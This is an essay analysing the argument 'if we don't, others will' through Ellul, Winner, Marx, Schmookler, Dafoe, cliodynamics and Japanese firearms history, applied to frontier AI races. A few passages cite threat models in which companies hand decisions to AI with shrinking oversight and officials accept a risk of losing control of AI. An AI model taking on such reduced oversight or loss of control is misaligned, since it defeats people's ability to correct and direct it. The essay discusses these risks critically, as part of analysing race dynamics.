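# Technological competition and the argument "if we don't, others will"

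## The claim and the ideas it rests on

"If we don't, others will" is an argument for building or using a technology despite doubts about it. People who make the argument say that rivals will have the technology anyway, so holding back would change little except who comes out ahead. This draws on an older idea, common to economics and the philosophy of technology, that competition spreads whatever methods work best, so people have less control over their society's tools than they suppose. Companies and governments now use the argument to justify building advanced artificial intelligence.

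A theatre audience shows the pattern at its simplest. Someone in the front row stands up to see better. The people directly behind can no longer see the stage, so they stand too, and so on back through the rows until everyone is standing. They all see about as well as they did sitting down, but now their legs hurt. Nobody can fix this alone, because the first person to sit down again can't see the stage. Emerich (1977), in *Progress on Tiptoe*, told much the same story about a circus crowd to explain the economist Fred Hirsch's argument that growth disappoints people once they want things that cannot become more plentiful.

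Nobody in the theatre has made a mistake, because for each person standing was better than sitting behind someone who stood. Nor are the spectators vain or envious; they just want to see the play. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, finds this point in Hirsch: wasteful competition can arise over any desirable good whose supply cannot grow much, even among people who care nothing for status. Suppose many people apply for three attractive jobs, which go to those with the best qualifications. If everyone responds by studying for longer, there are still only three jobs, and the extra years are wasted compared with what the applicants could have had by coordinating.

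### Technique, competitive comparison and selection

Standing up to see is a technique in the French sociologist Jacques Ellul's sense of the word, a method that people choose for its efficiency, with or without a machine. Ellul's own definition, reproduced in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique*, is broader and covers all the methods, in any activity, that people have reached by reasoning and that are as efficient as the stage of development allows. A single technique is one of those methods. It can be a loom or a missile, but *The Technological System* also counts organisational practices, and The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* gives standardised school tests and financial traders' mathematical models as examples. Ellul also held that people adopt the more efficient technique more or less automatically, and rivalry is one possible explanation.

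In competitive comparison, rivals measure themselves against each other, and those with the less effective method lose, copy the better one or withdraw. In the theatre example, a spectator behind a standing row can lose by staying seated and seeing nothing, copy by standing, or withdraw by going home.

Selection is the spread of a method because its users survive, grow or find imitators, whether or not anyone prefers the result. Animals with a useful trait leave more offspring. A firm with a cheaper process takes orders from its competitors and expands. Shopkeepers copy each other. In an interview with Evonomics, the economist Robert Frank described how a shop sign works only if it stands out from the signs next to it, so each has to be taller, stick out further and shine brighter, and the street fills with ugly signs. No shopkeeper wanted such a street, and the definition says "whether or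 not anyone prefers the result" to include cases like this, where a method spreads everywhere although its users would rather nobody used it.

If "effective" means only "whatever ended up spreading", then the statement that rivalry spreads effective methods is true by definition and therefore uninformative. The New Atlantis reports that one sociologist criticized Ellul's book in a similar way, saying its thesis was largely true by definition, so no evidence could count against it. Avoiding this circularity requires saying what makes a method effective before looking at whether it spread.

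### Effective at what?

In the narrow sense used here, one method is more effective than another if it is better at winning the contest in question. It need not be better for the contestants or anyone else.

In The American Interest's *Charles Darwin Economist* (2011), Frank uses two animals to distinguish traits that help both the individual and its species from traits that help the individual at the species' expense. Gazelles are fast because predators such as the cheetah caught the slow ones. Since the threat came from another species, greater speed was, up to a point, good for both the individual gazelle and gazelles generally. Bull elk, however, use their antlers against each other in fights over access to females, where only relative size counts. Each mutation for larger antlers helped its bearer and spread, and the process seems to have levelled off with the largest antlers more than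 four feet across and more than forty pounds in weight. In dense woodland those antlers slow a bull down, making it easier for wolves to kill him. Elk would be better off as a group with much smaller antlers, but a bull born with smaller ones loses his fights and leaves few calves.

Frank reports that economists answer the comparison of markets to elk by arguing that competition can select for things people want. Suppose a blade guard on a table saw costs an employer $50 a week and is worth $100 a week to the woodworker. If his present employer won't fit one, a rival can offer him a job with a guard at $75 a week less pay. The worker and the new employer each gain $25 a week, and guards spread through the trade. Frank replies that the worker may well turn the offer down. Lower pay would put him behind other workers, against whom he must bid for a house near a good school, though he might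 gladly accept the same pay cut in return for a guard if everybody had to.

How many real woodworkers reason like this is an empirical question that the arithmetic can't settle. But the disagreement does show that competition tends to benefit the competitors when success depends on how good a thing is in itself, and may not when success depends on how it ranks against others.

The people who judge a competition also partly decide what counts as winning. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability in the AI industry, argues that a company able to show who checked its system, who could have stopped it and who answers for the outcome will beat its competitors if buyers, insurers and owners ask those questions and act on the answers. If they don't ask, the first company to pay for such safeguards gains nothing from them.

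### Three claims in one phrase

People who say "if we don't, others will" may be making any of three claims, and they often switch between them. The causal claim is that rivalry spreads effective methods, and history and economics bear on it. The predictive claim is that others will do this particular thing, and supporting it requires knowing what particular rivals can do and what they intend. The justifying claim is that we therefore may do it, or even should, which also requires a premise about what is right or whose interests count.

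Ice hockey shows how the causal claim can be true while the predictive claim is false. The economist Thomas Schelling, in a 1978 book that the Taipei Times (2005) recounts, noted that hockey players left to themselves skate without helmets, yet in secret ballots almost always vote for a rule that requires them. He explained that playing without a helmet gives a small edge, perhaps because the player sees or hears a little better, or intimidates his opponents. When every player does it, the edge cancels out and the risk of injury remains. The causal claim is therefore true, because rivalry leads players to go without helmets. If the league adopted and enforced the rule, a player who took off his helmet would still see a little better. But he would be wrong to say "if I don't play bareheaded, the others will", because the others would keep their helmets on.

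The causal claim has always been that methods that give an edge spread where rivals are free to use them and want to win. It still holds even though rivalry no longer spreads anything on that rink, because the condition is no longer met there. The prediction leaves the condition out. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the corresponding point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's. If other actors, such as China, are not planning to build AGI rapidly, there is no urgent need to race towards it. This would be true even if the same countries competed fiercely over everything else.

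A thought experiment in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) helps test the justifying claim. An imaginary company called OpenMind leads the field in whole-brain emulation, the copying of a brain's workings into software, and its plans involve harming an emulated mind called Emma. If firms that mistreat their emulations do get ahead, and OpenMind's rivals are about to mistreat theirs, then the causal and predictive claims are both true. But Emma is not a competitor and gains nothing from any firm's victory. In other domains, people require a very strong justification for harming one individual for the possible benefit of others, and a forecast about OpenMind's rivals does not obviously weaken that requirement.

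A defender of OpenMind could answer that some emulation will suffer whichever firm goes first, so refusing would spare nobody. That may be true, but the answer also assumes that an act is permissible if it leaves the outcome no worse, which no study of competition could establish.

The same paper argues that the rationale has a perverse effect. If every company acts on the thought that its rivals will mistreat emulations, together they create the competition they feared, whereas if they all disregard the thought, the competition weakens. This objection applies more strongly to a leading company than to a minor one, which might truthfully say that hardly anyone would notice its restraint. The paper therefore places a special burden on OpenMind as the front runner.

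Saying that someone may do something is also different from saying that they should. The spectator in the third row may stand, but nobody would say that he has a duty to. Advocates of an AI race usually claim that a nation should race, and *Against racing to AGI* distinguishes two arguments for this. The first is that a nation should race if racing is in its self-interest. The second is that it is morally desirable for a particular side, such as the United States, to win. Someone can accept either argument and reject the other.

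### Why the argument attaches to frontier AI

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. There cannot be many such companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if computing clusters and training runs come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, start-ups, universities and open-source projects will no longer be feasible alternatives. The race between the few remaining companies puts strong pressure on each of them, and they add to that pressure themselves.

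Those who favour racing typically expect powerful AI to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that rivals cannot undo. *Against racing to AGI* remarks that losing would be much less frightening without that expectation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) holds that developing AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, which would put cautious developers at a disadvantage. *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, treats both AI developers and nations as rational parties who can jointly bring about an outcome that none of them wants.

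Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, takes the causal claim furthest in TIME's *Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*. In his scenario, companies hand more and more decisions to AI systems, with less and less oversight, because those that resist "don't stand a chance", and nations face the same pressure. Hendrycks offers this conjecture about the future as a warning, but a developer can use it as an excuse, because it describes what companies lose by refusing and leaves open whether they should refuse anyway.

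A developer or official who believes that a technology could end in catastrophe needs an excuse for going ahead with it, and the easiest one to find is what rivals are doing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that officials in a future race could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. It adds that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the danger of losing ground to competitors.

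## Ellul and Winner on rivalry and the automatic choice of technique

The claim that people adopt the more efficient technique automatically comes from the second chapter of Ellul's *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964. Ellul calls this the automatism of technical choice. He argues that once measurement has shown which method gives the better result, nobody really chooses between them, just as nobody chooses whether four is greater than three. In his view, a manager or surgeon who seems to be deciding only records results, which a machine could also do.

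People do sometimes give up an efficient method. Industrialists, for example, concentrated production in enormous plants and later tried to spread it out again. Ellul replies that they had analysed the results and found the big plants less efficient from another point of view. That answer would cover any reversal, which supports the complaint that his thesis is true by definition. His comparison with arithmetic doesn't help him either. Four is greater than three on a single scale, but people can judge a factory by its output per worker, by how steadily it produces or by how many workers it injures, and someone has to choose which measure to use.

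Rivals can determine which measure of success matters. An army that wants to survive has to care about what wins battles, and a firm has to care about what its customers will pay for, even if its managers would prefer another measure.

### Lose or copy

Ellul's clearest passage on rivalry concerns someone who would rather keep to traditional, personal or moral ways of doing things. He may do so, but he will then be competing with a power "against which there is no efficacious defense", and he will lose. Or he can adopt technique and win, but fall into what Ellul calls technical slavery. Ellul thinks modern people cannot withdraw from this competition, whereas in the Roman Empire a man could still go off and live as a hermit, and the law could do little about it.

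Ellul's examples come mostly from politics and war. Lenin developed a political method that let even mediocre politicians do fairly well with few resources. German military technique, according to Ellul, let Hitler hold out for three years against an enemy with roughly five times his men, machines and economic strength. People who face propaganda can answer it only with propaganda. The first two cases suggest that a good method can make up for a shortage of resources for a while, but Germany still lost the war to the side with more resources.

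Ellul also uses war and trade to explain how technique spread to countries that had not developed it themselves. Colonial armies brought machines and organisation with them. The people they defeated adopted these, partly out of admiration and fear and partly because the same machines might one day help them drive the conquerors out. Trade could spread technique more gently. Oil tankers of more than 30,000 tons needed deep channels and special docks, and French ports without them had to unload the oil into small boats, which added about three dollars a ton. Ellul says France clearly could not go on like that, and he describes how its new port at Lavera had to meet international requirements. But a country can choose to pay an extra three dollars a ton, and how much this harms it depends partly on whether foreign competitors pay it too.

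Rivalry can't fully explain automatism, because rivalry is ancient and Ellul thinks automatism is modern. He reports that the great sword of sixteenth-century Swiss soldiers came in at least nine forms, and he attributes the variety to the smiths' habits and tastes. If war forced everyone to adopt the best weapon, we would expect fewer forms. Perhaps they all worked about equally well, in which case war would not have favored any one of them. According to Ellul, methods spread slowly before the eighteenth century, and efficiency was only one of many reasons people chose them. So on his account, rivals force convergence only where people can compare methods and copy them quickly.

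### Marx and the shelved machines

Karl Marx described the pressure of rivals long before Ellul, in *Capital* (1867). In a passage that Shmoop's *Das Kapital Society and Class Quotes* reproduces, he says that capital takes no account of the worker's health unless society forces it to. The individual capitalist's good or bad will makes no difference, because free competition imposes the laws of capitalist production on him "as a coercive force external to him". People now call this the coercive laws of competition. For example, a mill owner who shortens the working day out of kindness has higher costs than rivals who don't.

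Marx says that the pressure exists under free competition and that society can override it, for instance with a law that shortens the working day in every mill at once. The slogan "if we don't, others will" leaves out both conditions.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner contrasts Marx with Ellul in *Autonomous Technology* (1977), a study of the idea that technology has escaped human control. For Marx, if the product of labour confronts the worker as an alien power, that can only be because it belongs to someone else. For Ellul, the owner hardly matters, because anyone in charge would have to make the same decisions.

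Yet owners matter a good deal in Ellul's own passage on inventions that capitalists hold back. He says companies buy the patents on new machines and never build them. Sometimes they buy machines already in use and destroy them, and his example is England's largest glass factory in 1933. They do this because new machines arrive before the old ones have paid for themselves. Ellul still counts this as evidence for automatism, arguing that capitalism obstructs technical progress, suffers crises of overproduction and unemployment, and will eventually be crushed by that progress. The case reads more naturally as evidence against automatism, because the owners considered a more efficient machine and decided against it.

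Competition can spread a machine that a monopolist might leave unused. Suppose a glassmaker spends $10 on labour and fuel for each crate of glass, and must earn another $5 a crate to recover what he paid for his machine. A new machine would make a crate at a total cost of $12. If he owns the patent on it and has no competitors, he should leave it unused, because he has already paid for the old machine and running that costs only $10 a crate. But a newcomer who can buy the new machine can charge $13 and undercut the old price of $15. The glassmaker can match the $13, but he will never recover the full cost of his old machine, and the new one spreads.

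Shelving depends on keeping the machine away from rivals, so it supports the view that competition drives adoption. It also shows that competition between firms rewards profit, and rewards technical efficiency only as far as it is profitable. The glassmaker without rivals will still buy the new machine once his old one wears out, because he then faces $12 against $15. In this example monopoly delays the technique, and the delay gives him a real choice about timing that Ellul's theory denies him.

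Ellul's forecast has also not come true so far. He cites a writer who thought the Soviet Union could let technical progress continue unhindered by profit. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and capitalism still exists.

### A country with no rivals

Ellul argues that technique would keep growing even in a country without enemies or foreign trade, because each technique creates problems and openings that call for more techniques. He calls this self-augmentation. For example, after the flying shuttle of 1733, weavers needed more yarn than spinners could make. The spinning jenny then produced more yarn than the weavers could use, and Cartwright's loom solved that problem. Similarly, kitchen waste-disposal units make housework easier but pollute the rivers, so engineers have to find a way to put oxygen back into the water.

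Winner says self-augmentation depends on three conditions: people everywhere are willing to seek out and use new techniques, every technical field has an organised system for producing them, and there are existing techniques to combine and modify. Rivalry is not one of these conditions, so if the isolated country met all three, its engineers would go on inventing and its people would go on adopting new techniques. They might do so more slowly, and they could stop without being conquered.

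Technology would develop much less if people weren't willing to pursue it. Hero of Alexandria built a primitive steam engine in antiquity, but it remained a toy. Ellul says that inward-looking societies, which worked just enough to support themselves, survived alongside conquering ones until the nineteenth century. Winner says that in places that actively opposed modern technology, such as nineteenth-century China, development had to wait until a colonial power overrode the opposition or an upheaval at home brought technology's supporters to power. Rivalry seems to matter most where people don't already believe in efficiency, because it can impose a technique on them anyway.

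In one of his main examples, atomic research, Ellul says that by 1939 researchers in Germany, Norway, the Soviet Union, the United States and France had reached almost the same point, which he takes as a sign that discoveries follow from earlier discoveries. But he also admits that governments would not have spent so much on this research if they had not been preparing for war. His evidence therefore implies that military rivalry was necessary to fund the bomb but not to advance the science.

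Self-augmentation also supports a version of "others will" that involves no competition. Winner cites the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, who found that the telephone, the telegraph and photography each had two or more independent inventors at about the same time. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, recalling how he and other captured German scientists heard about Hiroshima, argued that if Otto Hahn had not discovered uranium fission, Fermi or Joliot might have done so a few years later. That may well be right, but Hahn made his discovery in 1938, and a delay of a few years would have lasted through much of the war. Winner also criticises Ellul for passing over the difference between making a discovery and putting it to use. Even if someone else was bound to discover fission, that doesn't make it inevitable that another person or country would have built a bomb.

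### Winner's imperative, reverse adaptation and drift

Winner looked for what is sound in the idea that technology is out of control. The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* quotes him asking "What governs?" instead of the usual "Who governs?" He wanted to know whether a technological society has requirements that bind whoever holds power.

Winner's technological imperative is the requirement that people rearrange a technology's surroundings so that it can work. A country that wants cars, for example, must also supply factories, repair shops, fuel and roads. This is much weaker than the imperative in Ellul, who quotes a French politician's remark about the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary," and calls it a master phrase for all technical evolution. Winner's imperative is conditional, so a country that doesn't want cars need not build the roads. It doesn't explain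 why a country would want cars, though a rival with motorised troops might be one reason.

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their ends to suit the means they have, as Mars Hill Audio explains in its introduction to an excerpt from his book. A school might adopt standardised tests to measure how well its pupils read, and end up teaching them to pass the tests. This can happen in a school with no competitors, though ranking schools by their results would presumably make it worse. Reverse adaptation also complicates any claim that the best method won, because people may have changed their goals after adopting the method.

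Winner uses "drift" for change that nobody steers. Many innovations, each with its own limited purpose, interact in ways that no person or institution foresaw. His best illustration is Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s. They chose it deliberately, because it let them round up the reindeer in a single operation. But herders no longer spent the winter close to their animals, and the tame reindeer went wild, so that only organised groups of snowmobiles could catch them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford to buy and run the machines, sold their animals and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian society became unequal very quickly.

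Some families copied their neighbours and others withdrew, as in ordinary competition, but the snowmobiles had also changed the reindeer, so the old method no longer worked. Even a family with no wish to get ahead of its neighbours would have needed a snowmobile to catch wild reindeer. A technique can therefore become compulsory through its effect on a shared resource, as well as through competition between its users.

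It is also on drift that Winner differs most from Ellul. He describes currents of innovation moving in several directions towards uncertain destinations, rather than a process with an inevitable conclusion. He rejects Ellul's views that science and technique are now the same thing and that knowledge accumulates in a straight line. But he does not conclude that people are in control. He says many harmful side effects were foreseeable, and societies let them happen because they expected the good surprises to outweigh the bad ones. In a separate essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, he calls the idea that technology develops solely from an internal dynamic "naive technological determinism".

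### Could people resist?

Critics have accused Ellul of that kind of determinism, and his style encourages the accusation. He writes that technique selects, eliminates and refuses to tolerate moral judgments, as though it had a will of its own. Winner defends this as a metaphor and notes that social scientists also treat "society" and "bureaucracy" as things in themselves.

Ellul replies, in a passage Winner quotes from the American edition, that his forecast holds only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself" and no other decisive event intervenes. He does not deny that individuals act or that they have some inner freedom, but he says their acts at present have no influence on how society, politics or the economy works. In the second chapter he is far less guarded, writing that the individual has no freedom of choice and that no power on earth can withstand the pressure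 of technique. Ellul can hold both positions only if the chapter describes what happens while people go along with technique.

The reply also leaves open who would have to pull himself together. If people adopt techniques because they believe in efficiency, each can stop when he loses that belief. But if a rival forces the choice, anyone who refuses alone will lose, according to Ellul's own dilemma, so the rivals would have to refuse too.

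## Selection between societies

Ellul described a person who must either adopt technique or lose to those who have. Whole societies can face the same dilemma, and the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler built a theory of history on it. In *The Parable of the Tribes*, Schmookler (1984) imagines several tribes living within reach of each other. If they all choose peace, they can all have it. But suppose one tribe wants to expand and has found a better way to arm or organise its warriors. It wipes out one neighbour and takes the land. It conquers another and makes the survivors live under its system. A third tribe flees to a remote place nobody else wants, and the aggressor takes its territory. A fourth resists, but to succeed it has to become more like the aggressor.

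A tribe threatened by an aggressive neighbour faces what Schmookler calls destruction, transformation, withdrawal or imitation. In each case, the aggressor's methods spread over more territory. He calls these methods "the ways of power", defining power as the ability to get one's way against someone else's will. One ambitious tribe is enough to start the process, and its neighbours can't stop it by staying peaceful.

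Selection between societies can only work if they differ. Schmookler thinks hunter-gatherer bands were too alike for it to matter much which of them prevailed. Farming changed this about ten thousand years ago. Farmers could live together in much larger numbers, under many kinds of rule and with many kinds of tools, and their societies could grow until they ran into each other. Some of their differences then helped some societies win conflicts, as when people with iron weapons beat people with copper ones, or riders beat people on foot. The losers' ways of life disappeared or were replaced by the winners', so later conflicts were between societies that were on average better at fighting.

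This selection does not require people to care mainly about power. Schmookler compares it to the darkening of British moths. After coal dust blackened their surroundings, predators could easily spot the pale moths, so the population became darker over many generations, even though being dark never became the purpose of a moth's life.

### How fast a technique spreads

A small calculation shows what the speed depends on. Suppose that in each generation every society is next to one other, chosen at random, and that a fraction c of these pairs go to war. When a society with the technique fights one without it, the society with the technique wins with probability w, and the loser takes on the winner's ways. If p is the share of societies that already have the technique, then the share rises in each generation by an average of

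c(2w − 1)p(1 − p).

Suppose a fifth of the pairs of societies fight each generation, and societies with the technique win three out of four wars against societies without it. The technique then takes about 44 generations, or more than a thousand years, to spread from 10% of societies to 90%. If there are no wars, or if societies with the technique win only half of them, the share of societies that have it doesn't change on average.

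The example's least realistic assumption is that losers always adopt the winner's ways. Schmookler himself gives counterexamples. The Romans left many local customs alone because they found that tolerance made conquered peoples easier to rule. In Peru, first the Incas and then the Spanish collected tribute while village life went on much as before. He thinks conquerors change a society most when they are far ahead of it, which is why Rome changed France and Spain more than the Middle East. If half of all conquests leave the conquered people's methods unchanged, the thousand years in the example become two thousand.

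Schmookler says that selection for power is irresistible in the long run, but he doesn't say how long that is. This makes the claim hard to test, since a people who have kept their old ways for five centuries might still be conquered later. Elsewhere he makes the weaker claim that selection for power is one important force among several, and he grants that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them.

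Schmookler's list of outcomes also leaves out alliances. Five weak tribes that promise to defend each other might stop the aggressor with the spears they already have. Schmookler could reply that an alliance is a way of increasing power, so the tribes have imitated the aggressor. But then any successful defence would count as imitation, even if the five tribes kept nearly everything they valued about their way of life.

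### Copying before the defeat

A society can imitate a stronger rival without first losing a war to it. Schmookler says that moths with human intelligence would have looked for ways to darken themselves. His main example is Japan, which had to "industrialize or be gobbled up", in the words of an anthropologist he quotes.

Japanese officials learned from traders at Nagasaki that Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War (1839–1842). In 1853 an American squadron under Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, to demand that Japan open its ports. Treaties signed in 1858 took away Japan's control over its tariffs and its right to try most Western residents in its own courts. In 1868 a new government took power in the name of the Meiji emperor. Within about five years it had abolished the feudal domains and introduced conscription. It modelled its army first on France's and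 later on Germany's, and its navy on Britain's. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

No Western power had conquered Japan, so this was mostly imitation in anticipation of defeat. But Western warships did bombard two domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, in 1863 and 1864, and men from those domains went on to lead the new government.

Japan may not have been forced to industrialise. Siam, now Thailand, also kept its independence, with much less industry than Japan. It did so partly by reforming its government and partly because Britain and France found it useful to have a country between their colonies. But Siam had to give up a good deal of territory, so it seems fair to say that Japan would have run a serious risk by not industrialising.

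Elimination spreads techniques only through actual wars, but it works even if nobody understands why the winners won. Anticipatory imitation can be much faster, as the few decades of Meiji reform show, but it depends on what people believe about their rivals. They may overestimate the threat or copy something that had nothing to do with the rival's success. Leaders may also want the change for other reasons. Schmookler points out that the rulers of former colonies were often among the most westernised people in them, and that their subjects didn't always share their enthusiasm. The Shah of Iran warned in 1978 that a third-class country would be crushed, and a year later his own people had driven him out.

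### Dafoe's mechanism and the conditions it needs

The political scientist Allan Dafoe turned this kind of reasoning into a more careful theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He treats technological determinism as a family of claims that stress one or both of two tendencies, though he observes that the term is mostly a label critics use to dismiss a claim. Technology may be autonomous, developing along a path nobody controls, and it may shape society by changing how people live and organise themselves. The second tendency can occur without much of the first. The Skolt reindeer herders chose their snowmobiles freely, so the technology had little autonomy in its adoption, but the machines then transformed their society.

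Dafoe's opponents are the constructivists, sociologists who emphasise how people's interests and disagreements determine what a technology becomes. Their standard example is the bicycle. Athletic young men liked the high-wheeled models of the 1870s because they were fast and daring, while many other people thought them dangerous, so the groups disagreed about what made a bicycle good. Dafoe argues that constructivists and determinists can both be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis. A historian who studies one workshop over ten years will find people arguing and making choices, but one who compares continents over several centuries may find that most societies ended up with similar weapons and factories anyway.

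Dafoe calls his explanation for the large-scale pattern military–economic adaptationism. Societies can try many combinations of machines and institutions, but military and economic competition limits which ones survive. He treats this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, in which something selects among the variants that people produce. The constructivist account fits when people's preferences drive selection, as riders' preferences did with bicycles, but the outcome looks more determined when selection depends on survival in war or trade.

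The condition about scale limits what anyone can conclude from the theory. Even if every major power adopts a decisive weapon within a century, a government deciding whether to build one this year doesn't know whether a particular rival will have it in five years or fifty.

Selection between societies also requires contests to be frequent, or at least likely enough that people fear them. The technique must give a large advantage in those contests, because differences in numbers, leadership and luck can easily outweigh a small one. These two conditions correspond to c and w in the calculation above and are enough for selection by elimination. Imitation also requires that outsiders can see what the technique achieves and can copy it. Copying can be hard even for a rich country. China bought modern warships from Germany and Britain but still lost to Japan in 1895, partly because it had not reorganised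 its forces to use them well.

Some direct evidence suggests that the first condition matters. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. They find that, over about two centuries, adoption sped up when power was less concentrated in a few states, which they take to mean more competition. The finding covers technology in general, much of which had civilian uses, so it doesn't show that fear made a particular country adopt a particular technology.

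### Testing the theory on states

The most ambitious tests concern large states, which are a technique in Ellul's broad sense because they are a way of organising people. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) describes a computer simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia. The map is divided into squares, and each farming square starts with a small independent society. Societies can acquire institutions that help large numbers of strangers cooperate. These institutions are a burden, so they tend to disappear unless something favours them, and in the model war does. A winning society annexes territory and may impose its institutions on the people there. Military techniques start near the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted nomads, and spread from square to square, making it more likely that a war wipes out the loser's institutions.

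Turchin and colleagues compared the simulation with historical maps of large states from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. *Can Math Explain History* reports that the simulation accounted for two-thirds of the variation in where those states arose. On this measure, 100% would mean the simulation got every place right, and 0% that it did no better than treating all places as average. When they removed the spread of military techniques from the simulation, the score fell to 16%.

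The drop to 16% is impressive, but it comes from comparing the full model with the same model minus one of its main parts. A model in which trade or irrigation produced large states might do better. Military techniques in the simulation also spread outwards from the steppe, so their apparent effect may be due to other consequences of living near it. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, used statistics instead of a simulation and found that distance from the steppe was a good predictor of where large societies developed. This supports the geographical pattern but doesn't show what caused it.

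Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues later tried to compare the rival explanations directly in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022). They used Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies as numbers and categories. They measured a society's complexity by its size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and how specialised its government was. They tested 17 possible causes, in more than 100,000 combinations, to see which best predicted later complexity. The best-supported combination included rising agricultural productivity and new military technologies, above all iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

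*Spread of the cycles*, a paper on feedbacks in human history, describes a "competitive ratchet" in which better harvests support larger armies, which farming states then use against less productive neighbours. In this account, war plays a large role in selection between societies, but it is not the only factor.

### How much the tests prove

The quality of Seshat's data is a serious worry. In 2019 a team including Whitehouse and Turchin used Seshat to argue, in the journal *Nature*, that belief in moralising gods came after the rise of complex societies. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the analysis had treated missing evidence about such beliefs as evidence that the beliefs were absent, and that the conclusion depended on this. The team retracted the paper in 2021. Some historians also complained that research assistants had done much of the coding without enough help from specialists.

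Weapons leave better traces than beliefs, so the same mistake may do less harm in a study of iron and cavalry. But large, literate states leave more evidence of every kind. If researchers record fewer weapons for small societies because less evidence has survived, military technology and complexity will seem to rise together even where they didn't. Many of the studies in this area also share a data source, so they aren't independent checks on each other. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical and statistical work on history, counts eight quantitative works on the evolution of social complexity, six of which use the Seshat database.

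It is also hard to tell cause from effect. The 2022 study used the variety and sophistication of military technologies as a proxy for the intensity of conflict, according to Complexity Science Hub's *Blossoms Through Time*, a visualisation of the results. A rich and well-governed state can afford more cavalry, so perhaps complexity produced the weapons. Turchin and his co-authors try to rule this out by checking which came first. That helps, but growing trade, for example, could have brought a society better weapons first and a larger government later.

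Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues found in *Rise of the war machines* that world population size, connections between regions, and breakthroughs such as iron working and horse riding all strongly predicted changes in military technology. A state's own population, territory and quality of government played no major role, which counts against the idea that big states simply invented better weapons. The importance of connections fits the theory, because people have to hear about a weapon before they can copy it. But it also fits competing theories, since the same routes carried crops, coins and writing.

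Many archaeologists doubt the warfare theory. At a debate that Turchin describes in *Is War Creative*, Sander van der Leeuw and Tim Kohler argued that other processes produced complexity and that war was an unfortunate side effect of it. According to Big Think, Turchin has said that most archaeologists oppose the theory because they dislike the idea that something so horrible could have good effects. Even if he is right about their motives, they could still be right about the evidence. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* reports that societies have often become smaller and simpler, though increases in size and complexity seem to be more common.

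On balance, the tests make it likely that war helped large, organised states to spread over thousands of years. They provide much less evidence about single techniques over short periods, because a study that follows societies from century to century can't show whether one of them could have safely gone without a particular weapon for fifty years.

### Japan's guns

Japan before Perry looks like a counterexample, because it is said to have given up guns, an effective weapon, for more than two centuries. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543, when warlords were fighting for control of the country. Local smiths soon learned to make them, and within a few decades gunners were important in major battles. The theory would predict this, since the warlords fought constantly and everyone could see what the guns did.

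Noel Perrin, an American essayist, made what happened next famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He thought that by the end of the sixteenth century Japan probably had more guns than any European country. The Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who had won the wars, then brought gunsmiths under central control, restricted whom they could sell to and ordered fewer and fewer guns. In Perrin's telling, the large warrior class disliked a weapon that let a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and swords had a beauty and prestige that guns lacked. It also helped that the islands were hard to invade. Perrin, who had nuclear weapons in mind, offered the story as proof that a people can give up an advanced weapon.

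Historians of Japan have disputed much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), describes a countryside with plenty of guns, which farmers used to hunt and to keep boar and deer away from their crops. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and schools went on teaching gunnery. On this account, the Japanese stopped fighting wars with guns but never gave them up. Their military guns improved little while European armies moved on to better ones. The shoguns also limited how many castles a lord could keep and made lords spend long periods in Edo, which suggests that they restricted guns more to prevent rebellion than out of a love of swords.

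Isolation explains part of the case if it means a lack of enemies rather than a lack of knowledge. Although the shoguns restricted foreign contact in the 1630s, they let the Dutch go on trading at Nagasaki, and through them the Japanese could learn about European weapons and buy some. But after the Tokugawa destroyed their last great domestic rival at Osaka in 1615 and put down a large rebellion in 1637 and 1638, Japan had no major war for over two hundred years. The sea doesn't fully explain this peace, because the Mongols had twice crossed it to attack Japan, and Japan had itself invaded Korea in 1592. Japan's neighbours also chose not to attack.

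We can date Japan's wars without knowing anything about its guns, so a defender of the theory can't explain away awkward evidence just by saying that there must have been too little competition. The Japanese adopted guns quickly during the civil wars and did little to improve them during the long peace, which fits the theory. Takashima Shūhan, a Nagasaki official who had studied Western gunnery with Dutch help, demonstrated it near Edo in 1841, after news of Britain's early victories in the Opium War had reached Japan. China may have followed a similar course. Tonio Andrade argues in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that it fell behind Europe militarily partly because it fought few serious wars between the mid-eighteenth century and the Opium War.

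Even if Perrin's account were entirely correct, the shoguns restricted guns after they had beaten their rivals, and they could punish any lord who broke the rules, so no lord had to trust the others to disarm. Once foreign warships arrived, the shoguns' power over the lords no longer protected the country, and within a few years of Perry's visit the shogunate was buying Western ships and rifles.

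## Rivalry between firms

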